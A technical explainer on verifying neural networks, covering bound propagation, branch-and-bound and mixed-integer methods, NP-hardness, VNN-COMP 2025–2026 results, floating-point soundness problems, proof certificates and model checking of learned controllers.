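The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The upper limits on h are then 2a and z + 2(1 − a), and the best choice of a gives h ≤ 0.5z + 1. This is the same line as before, so the first answer is again 3. The solver then fixes individual a variables to 0 or 1, which gives the same case splits.

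The solver's speed depends on l and u. If the engineer uses −1000 and 1000 instead of calculating them, the encoding is still exact, but the first bound on y rises from 3 to 1001. This looser bound gives the solver much less information for deciding which cases to discard.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore tighten the limits before the search begins. They start with interval arithmetic. If this shows that a neuron is always on or always off, the neuron needs no extra variable or further work. Otherwise they solve a linear program, which is slower but gives tighter limits.

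On one classifier of handwritten digits, this preparation and the search took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and at least half the images needed no branching. When Tjeng and colleagues calculated the limits for all possible images instead of the small region around each one, the averages rose to 58 seconds and about 650 branches per image. The network's developers had trained it to resist small changes, which made it easier to verify.

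Their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an input. It also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Gurobi's poor performance in the Reluplex comparison was therefore probably due more to the encoding and its limits than to mixed-integer programming itself.

Because the solver optimises, it can find the distance to the nearest counterexample as well as answer yes-or-no questions. It can also determine exactly what share of test images have a counterexample. For one digit classifier, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, Tjeng and colleagues found counterexamples for 4.38% of test images and proved that the rest had none. An attack program alone could have found the counterexamples but not proved their absence for the other images.

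### Linear bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every neuron is slow in a large network. The CROWN family of methods instead computes linear bounds using matrix multiplications, which run quickly on graphics processors (GPUs).

CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with a line, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. This calculation gave y ≤ x1 + 2 for the small network. To find an upper limit on the output, CROWN uses a line above the ReLU for neurons that count positively towards the output and a line below it for neurons that count negatively.

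Drawing these lines requires limits on each neuron's sum, which CROWN can compute by running the same backward pass from that neuron. Tight limits on early neurons help with later ones. Suppose the small network had one more neuron, ReLU(y − 3.5). Interval bounds only show that y ≤ 4, so this neuron could be unstable. The linear bound y ≤ 3 shows that it is always off, so the verifier never has to split on it.

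The lower lines leave some freedom. For an unstable neuron, ReLU(z) ≥ αz is true for any slope α between 0 and 1. Suppose the property is y ≥ x1. Using the same slope for both neurons gives

y − x1 ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) − x1 = (2α − 1)x1

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can be as low as −1, so the proof fails. With α = 0.5, it is always 0, which proves the property without a split. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train networks. Every slope gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can make the bound looser but never wrong.

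β-CROWN deals with the information that comes from splitting. Consider the case where the first neuron is on and the second is off, and suppose the verifier needs an upper limit on y − 2x2. In this case y = x1 + x2, so the expression is x1 − x2. Over all allowed inputs this can be as large as 2, at (1, −1). But that input doesn't belong to the case, which requires x1 − x2 ≤ 0.

A linear-program solver would use the constraint x1 − x2 ≤ 0 automatically, while plain bound propagation ignores it. To find an upper limit on x1 − x2, β-CROWN subtracts β(x1 − x2) for some β ≥ 0, which gives (1 − β)(x1 − x2). Because x1 − x2 is never positive in this case, the subtraction can't lower the expression, so any upper limit on the new expression also holds for the old one. Setting β = 1 gives the correct limit of 0. The method adjusts the β values together with the slopes.

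The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, came first in the verification competition in 2025 and 2026. According to its team's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, it handles convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, and activation functions such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The team still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with limits calculated by α-CROWN.

### Cutting planes and smaller search regions

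Bounding neurons individually with lines limits how tight the output bound can be. On the small network, no choice of slopes brings the upper bound on y below 3 without a split, because the lines allow both neurons to be 1.5 at the input (1, 0).

A *cutting plane* is an extra inequality that every real run of the network satisfies, but that rules out some of these impossible combinations. One for the small network is

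h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

The inequality can be checked case by case. With both neurons on, the left side is 2x1, and x1 is at most 1. With one on, it is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and with both off it is 0. Adding this inequality gives y ≤ 2 directly. In this example the cut is nearly the same as the bound being proved, and checking it takes the same cases as the original proof. Cuts are worthwhile in larger networks, where one cut can tighten the bound in many cases at once. α,β-CROWN uses cuts in two of its components, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

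A verifier can also use results from earlier cases to rule out later ones. NeuralSAT, another verifier, does this with clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. If it finds, for example, that no counterexample can have neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off, it records this as a rule and skips that combination in the rest of the search.

Another improvement shrinks the set of inputs. Any counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 must satisfy x1 + 2 > 2.5, so the verifier can discard every input with x1 ≤ 0.5. Over the rest, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, and the line above each ReLU becomes 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is

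y ≤ 0.8(x1 + x2) + 0.4 + 0.8(x1 − x2) + 0.4 = 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

That proves the property in two passes, without splitting. The α,β-CROWN team added a method based on this idea, Clip-and-Verify, in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the team's own claim that the method can cut problem size and running time by more than half when verifying functions that prove a controller stable.

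### Choosing a method

The table shows each method applied to the property y ≤ 2.5 on the small network. The last column is a rule of thumb, since it can vary a lot between networks.

| Method | Result for y ≤ 2.5 | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | y ≤ 4, unknown | As a quick first pass, or to find neurons that are always on or off |
| Linear bound propagation | y ≤ 3, unknown | Large networks with small input regions |
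| Splitting on neurons | Proved with three cases | Many inputs and a manageable number of unstable neurons |
| Splitting on inputs | Proved with three ranges of x1 | Few inputs |
| Mixed-integer programming | Proved, and the exact maximum is 2 | Smaller networks, or when the question is "how much?" |

Splitting on inputs means cutting the input region into smaller boxes. On the small network, the linear bound is enough for x1 ≤ 0. Cutting the remainder at x1 = 0.5 gives limits of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once produces 32 boxes, which is easy to handle. Doing the same for a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The verifier PyRAT accordingly splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

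nnenum and NNV use star sets, which describe the reachable values exactly instead of only bounding them. Both tools carry this description through the network and split it whenever a neuron could be either on or off. NNV can use the result to construct the complete set of counterexamples. For the property y ≤ 1.5, it would return the whole violating region, about 14% of the input square, instead of a single point. This could help an engineer tell whether a fault occurs at an isolated point or across a range of operating conditions.

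In practice, tools combine these methods, starting with those that need the least computation. Kaulen and colleagues describe how NNV first runs a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and finally exact analysis where possible. An engineer with a new network can follow much the same order by hand. If the property is false, an attack will often show this in seconds, while a verifier that starts by attempting a proof could spend an hour on it.

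Under a time limit, a complete method can also answer "unknown". But as Tjeng and colleagues point out, it can settle more questions if given more time, while interval propagation cannot.

### Why the problem is hard in general

All the complete methods above can split the problem into exponentially many cases. Probably no method avoids this on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every correct "yes" answer comes with a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP.

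The problem is to decide whether some allowed input produces a given kind of output, such as one that violates the property. It is in NP because the on/off state of every neuron can serve as the evidence. Once these states are fixed, the network is linear, and checking whether a suitable input exists means solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time.

The other half of the proof translates a known NP-complete problem into a network. 3-SAT asks whether a formula such as the following, from Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, has a solution:

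(X1 ∨ X2 ∨ X3) ∧ (¬X1 ∨ X2 ∨ ¬X3) ∧ (¬X2 ∨ X3 ∨ X4)

Each bracket, or clause, has three entries, and at least one of them must be true. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable counts as 1 minus the input. For each clause, build

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − sum of the three entries)

If all three entries are false, the sum is 0 and c = 0. If at least one is true, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU gives 0 and c = 1. Let y be the total of the three c values. The formula has a solution if some input made of zeros and ones gives y = 3. For example, (0, 1, 1, 0) gives y = 3, while (1, 0, 1, 0) fails the second clause and gives y = 2.

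However, network inputs can be fractions. Setting every input to 0.5 makes each clause's sum 1.5, so every formula would appear to have a solution. To prevent this, add another output for each input x:

b = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5

Each b is 0 only if its x is 0 or 1. Suppose we ask the verifier for an input with y = 3 and every b equal to 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The network needs one ReLU per clause and two per variable, which makes 11 for this formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

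The proof in *Reluplex* had the same outline but contained errors. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the earlier proof's version of the b output accepted every input between 0 and 1, including fractions. The earlier proof also used the input itself as the evidence, without showing that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange did not doubt the result, and their repaired proof is the one outlined here.

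Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard if every weight and constant is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the one-layer result to networks made purely of ReLUs.

Sälzer and Lange showed that verification can be done in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. Neurons that are always on or always off for the inputs being checked behave linearly, so in practice the difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons, which can switch between the two. A network with 100,000 ReLUs can therefore be easier to verify for tiny changes to an image than a 300-neuron network over a wide range of flight conditions.

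NP-completeness describes the worst case. Unless P = NP, no verifier can be fast, sound and complete on every ReLU network. A particular trained network may be easier to verify, since training doesn't normally produce networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, but it can still be hard, as Reluplex's time-outs on ACAS Xu property 1 showed. Incomplete methods can finish quickly on any network because they are allowed to answer "unknown".

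The theory is less settled for activation functions other than ReLU. Bollig presents a proof that, for a rich language of properties and networks that may include sigmoid and tanh, whether any general decision method exists is equivalent to an open problem posed by Alfred Tarski. Tools can still use linear bounds to prove properties of such networks, but a complete method may not exist.

A counterexample to a property is usually easier to check than a proof that the property holds. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether the property holds is coNP-complete. Anyone can check that (1, 0) refutes y ≤ 1.5 by running the network once. A proof that a property holds may require a very large number of cases, and no one knows of a general way to make such proofs short. For ACAS Xu property 1, anyone unwilling to trust the verifier would have to go through tens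 of thousands of cases for each network.

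## What network verifiers achieve now and how their verdicts go wrong

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared network verifiers since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. All tools get the same networks, as ONNX files, and the same properties, as VNN-LIB files. An *instance* is one network, one property and one time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. The time limits in a benchmark usually add up to at most six hours, which allows about 100 seconds per instance if there are 200.

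A correct verdict earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A time-out or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict costs 150 points, so a tool that guesses loses points unless it is right at least 15 times in 16. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool on it gets 100. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, which makes 2,400 the highest possible score. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

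| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
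| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94%. Some of these were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a standard attack and then computes linear bounds without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs.

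Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. It combines known methods such as star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes with a new branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. It finished 65 points behind the winner with no penalties, which is impressive for code written largely by AI. The field is small, though, and participants supply many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, and Bak, who is also an organiser, contributed to three.

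### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

The table shows the share of instances that α,β-CROWN settled on some of the benchmarks. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Instances | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| ResNets, 100 classes of small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% | 80% |
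| ResNet, 200 classes of small images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 100% |

The ACAS Xu networks, with 300 neurons each, are now easy for verifiers. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The first 45 instances appear to be property 1 on each of the 45 networks. PyRAT proved each of these in under three seconds, while Reluplex had needed hours for a typical one.

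VGG-16 is a photograph classifier, and its 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values at once. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 in 2026. But each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one photograph, and the benchmark's description doesn't give the size of the changes. They are presumably small, which would leave most neurons always on or always off.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are more than a thousand times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN settled only about 60% of their instances, partly because their benchmark excludes every image that simple bounds could prove or an attack could break. Another benchmark has traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million parameters, most of them restricted to +1 or −1. No tool has proved any property of these networks in either year, though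 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties in 2026.

Comparisons between years are rough because the organisers redraw some of the instances. Several tools settled all 62 questions about Collins Aerospace's maintenance networks in both years, but 23 of the questions had counterexamples in 2025 and 17 did in 2026. The gain on CIFAR-100, from 129 to 160 of 200 instances, is probably too large to be explained by the redrawing alone. Progress on the other image benchmarks in the table was small or absent.

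### Training a network so that it can be verified

Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answer on each training image. *Certified training* also computes bounds on the network's outputs for all images within distance ε of the training image, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. The network learns both to be robust and to be easy to bound.

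Making a network easy to bound limits what it can express. For the network ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), intervals gave an upper limit of 4 instead of the true 2. For 2·ReLU(x1), which also has a maximum of 2, intervals give the exact limit. Certified training therefore favours the second network, even if the first fits the data better. The two networks differ at the input (0, 1), for example, where the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

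One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which combines the penalty from interval bounds with one from actual attacks. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no change of up to ε alters the label. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes.

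| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time-outs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

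Classifiers with ordinary training label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training them to be provably robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255, which are hard to see, lowers this to 57.19%, and the guarantee holds for only 35.49% of images. Few products could use a classifier that mislabels 43% of unaltered images, so for now this guarantee is mainly useful for research. A guarantee at 2/255 lowers accuracy much less.

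Time-outs make the certified figures hard to compare. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of its images. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the normal network's between 66.04% and 72.62%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these results which network is more robust.

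Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification tasks timed out. Running those 2,994 tasks one after another would take about 35 days of computing. The competition used 60 of the 60,000 tasks, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck 33, and no other tool settled more than 20.

### How the competition finds wrong verdicts

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation has to supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the organisers penalise every tool that claimed a proof. A false proof goes unpenalised unless another tool finds a counterexample, so the last column of the results table may miss some false proofs.

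Many of the recorded wrong verdicts seem to be faulty counterexamples. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties, and nnenum 54 of its 58, on one benchmark of small text classifiers. Neither had any penalties there in 2025, so the stricter 2026 rules for counterexamples are a likely cause.

A more worrying result, which drew no penalty, came from ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales. It reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT was much weaker elsewhere, with 35 proofs on CIFAR-100 to α,β-CROWN's 127. It may have a method that suits transformers, or some of its proofs may be false. The α,β-CROWN team, which built the transformer benchmark, warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers because the team removed most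 images with counterexamples. ACT got full marks under the rules, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark to 61.5.

### Rounding errors

Many verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Deployed networks often use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. As a result, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. The result depends on the order of the operations, which can differ between machines and software libraries.

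Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, presented efficient ways to find inputs that expose false proofs by two verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that rounding a verifier's bounds outwards, so that they always contain the exact result, is not enough to prevent false proofs. The deployed network may produce a different output from the one exact arithmetic would give.

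Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. A simplified version could use the sum (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 as a switch. A verifier working with 64-bit numbers, which have room for all the digits, would prove that the sum is 1 and so that the harmful part of the network stays off. If the deployed network runs with 32-bit numbers, the sum is 0 and the harmful part turns on. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such attacks. They also argue that bounding what the deployed network actually computes takes much more computation.

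Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch. For an honest developer, rounding mostly matters when an output lies very close to the limit, and proving a slightly stricter property leaves a margin for rounding error. An auditor checking someone else's network can't rely on this margin, since the developer may have designed the network to pass.

Borderline cases are common enough to have changed the competition's results. Kaulen and colleagues found that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the 2025 competition twice, once requiring an exact violation on their own machine and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. On CIFAR-100, NNV claimed to have proved 190 of the 200 instances. It came first on this benchmark with 100 points under exact scoring, but when the tolerance was allowed, counterexamples refuted 19 of its proofs and its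 score fell to 0.

NNV's other 171 proofs still counted as correct, although α,β-CROWN had proved only 100 instances. These verdicts may have come from NNV's method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The 2026 rules address the problem by running every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that violates the property exactly earns points and refutes any claimed proof. One that violates it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still earns points but doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof, so two tools can earn points for opposite verdicts. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, since results very close to the limit still depend on the details of the reference software.

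### When the deployed network is a different one

Sometimes researchers verify a substitute for the network that people use. One benchmark covers learned indexes, which predict where a database has stored a record. The original design is a tree of networks in which the first network selects which one to run next. Verifiers handle this selection poorly, so the benchmark uses a single larger network trained to do the same job. Another benchmark replaces the main part of the object detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. Both substitutes are reasonable for testing verifiers, but proofs about them don't apply to the original systems.

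Even a small change to a network after verification can make a proven bound false. Developers often round a network's weights to make it run faster. Suppose a verifier has proved that ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 2, and the conversion then changes the first weight from 1 to 1.01. At the input (1, 1) the output is now 2.01. It is safest to verify the final file again after every conversion. NNV's latest version can also handle small changes to the weights, so one proof covers a range of networks.

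### Tests with known answers

*SAT ReLU*, one of two benchmarks that test the verifiers themselves, translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, using much the same construction as the proof that verification is NP-complete. Fifty of the formulas have a solution, so their networks have a counterexample, and the other fifty do not. In 2025 SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of computing guaranteed bounds, answered 43 of these instances and got 33 wrong. Its developer has since added a mode for such problems that never claims a proof, and SobolBox made no mistakes on them in 2026.

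SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on the SAT ReLU benchmark. The property there requires one output to be no greater than 0, which rules out fractional inputs. A verifier that calculates a lower bound of 0.0000001 for that output when the true minimum is 0 would therefore wrongly conclude that no counterexample exists. Rounding may have caused SuperSimple's errors, but a bug could also have caused them.

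*SoundnessBench*, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains properties with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. In 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 properties, while NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. These proofs earned points under exact scoring, but under the tolerance of 10⁻⁶ the two tools' totals of wrong verdicts rose by exactly 12 and 18. In 2026 α,β-CROWN's only wrong verdict in the main track was on this benchmark, and the tool lost first place there as a result.

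The organisers are still considering whether to use known answers as the ground truth. For now, a verifier receives no penalty for a false proof on SoundnessBench if no tool finds the hidden counterexample.

Developers can also test a verifier without knowing the correct verdict. ACT's developers run the network on sample inputs and check that each value it computes lies within the verifier's limits. If a verifier claims that ReLU(x1 + x2) never exceeds 1.9, the input (1, 1) reveals the bug because the output is 2. The benchmark generator Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. If a verifier proves a property of one version and refutes it for the other, at least one verdict is wrong. A verifier can pass such tests and still have bugs.

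### Proofs that another program can check

A more reliable remedy is for the verifier to produce a certificate, an object that a small independent program can check. For a counterexample, the certificate is the input itself. For a proof, it can be a list of cases, each with instructions for combining the known limits. For the small network and the property y ≤ 2.5, the three cases from the earlier proof would become:

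- First neuron off: the output is at most 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1. Add half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of −x2 ≤ 1 to get an output of at most 2.
- Both neurons on: the output is 2x1. Double x1 ≤ 1 to get at most 2.
- First neuron on, second off: the output is x1 + x2. Add x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 to get at most 2.

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every input, that the line in the first case lies above the ReLU, and that the sums are right. These checks do not depend on how the verifier found the cases or the multipliers. By Farkas's lemma, whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of this kind proves it.

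The verifier can find the multipliers with imprecise arithmetic, because any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. The checker can recompute the bound with exact fractions and reject the certificate if the bound is too loose. The main drawback is that certificates for hard properties are large, because they need to cover many cases.

VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for proofs. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal and point to growing research on verifiers that produce them. Certificates could have settled whether ACT's 200 transformer proofs were valid. With certificates, it would also matter less whether a person or an AI wrote a tool like Vibecheck, because users would only have to trust the checker. But these certificates would still apply to a network that computes in exact arithmetic, so they wouldn't detect the attacks by Szász and colleagues or a change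 to the weights after verification.

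## Model checking a system that acts over time

A proof about a network covers one calculation from an input to an output. A controller repeats that calculation many times, and each output affects the next input, so every output can satisfy its property while the system moves towards an accident.

Suppose a neural network steers a car to keep it in its lane. Let x be the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, and let u = −0.5x be the steering command the engineer wants. A verifier has proved that the network's output is always within 0.1 of this command. If the car moves sideways by the network's output in metres at each step, its next offset is 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.1. The offset therefore shrinks until the car is within about 0.2 metres of the centre.

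The proof about the network still holds if the same network controls a car that responds five times as strongly, but the car no longer stays near the centre. Its next offset is x + 5u, which is −1.5x even if the network makes no error. A car that starts 0.2 metres off centre swings to 0.3 metres on the other side, then to 0.45, 0.68, 1.01 and 1.52 metres on alternating sides, and is more than 2 metres out after six steps.

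Conversely, a network can violate its property while the car stays in its lane. If the network in the first car makes a single error of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the car ends up at most 0.6 metres off centre and then drifts back.

To determine whether the car is safe, the verifier has to analyse the *closed loop*, which is the controller and its environment responding to each other over time. This requires a model of the environment, which can be a Markov chain if the environment has a finite number of states and known probabilities of moving between them.

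### A Markov chain worked by hand

A discrete-time Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to the next. The probabilities depend only on the current state, so the history before it makes no difference. Here is a chain for a system that handles one job at a time:

| From | To normal | To degraded | To finished | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
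| Degraded | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The property is that the system fails on at most 2% of jobs. In PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities, this is P≤0.02 [F failed]. Let p be the probability of ever failing from the normal state and q the probability from the degraded state. Then

p = 0.01 + 0.09q

q = 0.10 + 0.5p

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p = 0.019 + 0.045p, so p = 0.019 / 0.955, or about 1.99%. The property holds. Counting only the direct step from normal to failed would give 1%, about half the true figure.

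If the degraded system fails with probability 0.15 and finishes with probability 0.35, the same calculation gives 0.0235 / 0.955, or about 2.46%, which violates the property. The system violates the property once its failure probability in the degraded state exceeds about 10.1%, so the original 10% leaves almost no margin.

This matters if the 10% is an estimate. An engineer who has seen the degraded state 100 times, with 10 failures, can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is between roughly 5% and 18%. If the other numbers stay fixed, the probability of failing on a job is between 1.5% and 2.7%. If the true rate is 10%, the engineer would need around 280,000 visits to the degraded state to be confident that it is below 10.1%.

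### Checking a trained policy

Many systems also make choices, which a Markov decision process (MDP) can model. In each state, an agent picks an action and the environment then draws the next state at random. Suppose the degraded system can either carry on, with the probabilities above, or restart, which recovers with probability 0.80, finishes with 0.15 and fails with 0.05. The system fails on 1.56% of jobs if it always restarts when degraded and 1.99% if it always carries on.

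A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A checker can calculate the highest and lowest failure probability over all policies. For questions about reaching a state, it only has to consider policies that always take the same action in the same state (Gross et al., 2026, *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle*). In this example, even the worst policy has a failure probability under 2%, so the property holds for any neural network that chooses the actions, and nobody has to inspect the network.

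The worst policy is usually terrible; it might steer a robot into a wall. So the engineer has to check the policy that training produced. Fixing the policy removes the choices and turns the MDP back into a Markov chain.

The model checkers PRISM and Storm are widely used for such problems. PRISM has its own modelling language, which Storm, the newer tool, also reads. The engineer writes the environment in this language and the property in PCTL, and Storm calculates whether the property holds. Storm can also explore only the parts of the chain most relevant to the property, according to *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025).

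*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connected Storm to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. Starting at the initial state, the tool runs the neural network to get an action, adds to its model only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each of them. The network can have any architecture, because the tool never analyses its weights. With verifiers for single networks, by contrast, the difficulty depends on the neurons.

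Gross and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Task | States in the full model | States the policy reaches | Time to build | Time to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 s | about 0 | Falls into the water with probability 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 s | about 0 | Runs out of fuel with probability 0 |
| Obstacles, 10×10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | 226 s | Collides after 471 steps on average |
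| Obstacles, 11×11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s | 314 s | Collides after 546 steps on average |
| Obstacles, 12×12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | failed | None |

On the frozen lake, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. After 100,000 training episodes, the policy still falls into the water on 18% of attempts. The checker traced these falls to one square. The policy is safe until it gets there, but if it then slips the wrong way, its chance of reaching the goal drops to 76%.

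Fixing the policy shrinks some models much more than others. The taxi policy reaches only one state in 34. On the 10×10 grid, the policy reaches nearly all the states, but the number of transitions falls from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could handle the smaller one.

The tool spends most of its time building the chain, because it has to run the network once per state. The state counts on the grids are exactly 100³, 121³ and 144³, which fits one agent and two obstacles that can each be on any square. A third obstacle on the 10×10 grid would presumably raise the count to 100 million. This is state explosion again, and a better network verifier would not reduce the number of states.

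The result applies to the PRISM model. COOL-MC lets the engineer train the policy in one simulator and verify it in a separate PRISM model, and it assumes no formal relation between the two. If the real ice is more slippery than the modelled ice, the 18% figure is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists producing correct and useful abstractions of the learning environment as a current challenge for reinforcement learning. This seems harder than running Storm.

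COOL-MC can help with one kind of mismatch. Suppose the deployed taxi has a crude fuel gauge that can't tell levels 8, 9 and 10 apart. At each of these levels, COOL-MC lets the policy take any action it would take at any of the three. This gives the model choices again, so Storm calculates the best and worst cases.

### Reachable sets for continuous systems

A car's position and speed take continuous values, so a checker cannot list every possible state. It can instead calculate a *reachable set*, which contains every state the system could be in at a given step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers.

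Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the two usual requirements as formulas. Let I be the set of starting states, X_t the states reachable at step t, A(t) the unsafe states at that step, G the goal and T the last step. Then

avoid: X_t ∩ A(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to T

reach: for every x in I there is some t ≤ T at which the system that started at x is in G

Exact reachable sets are rarely computable, so tools use abstraction, computing larger sets that contain them. To show that the system reaches the goal G, they look for a single step at which the whole enlarged set lies inside G. This is stricter than the formula, which allows different starting states to reach G at different times.

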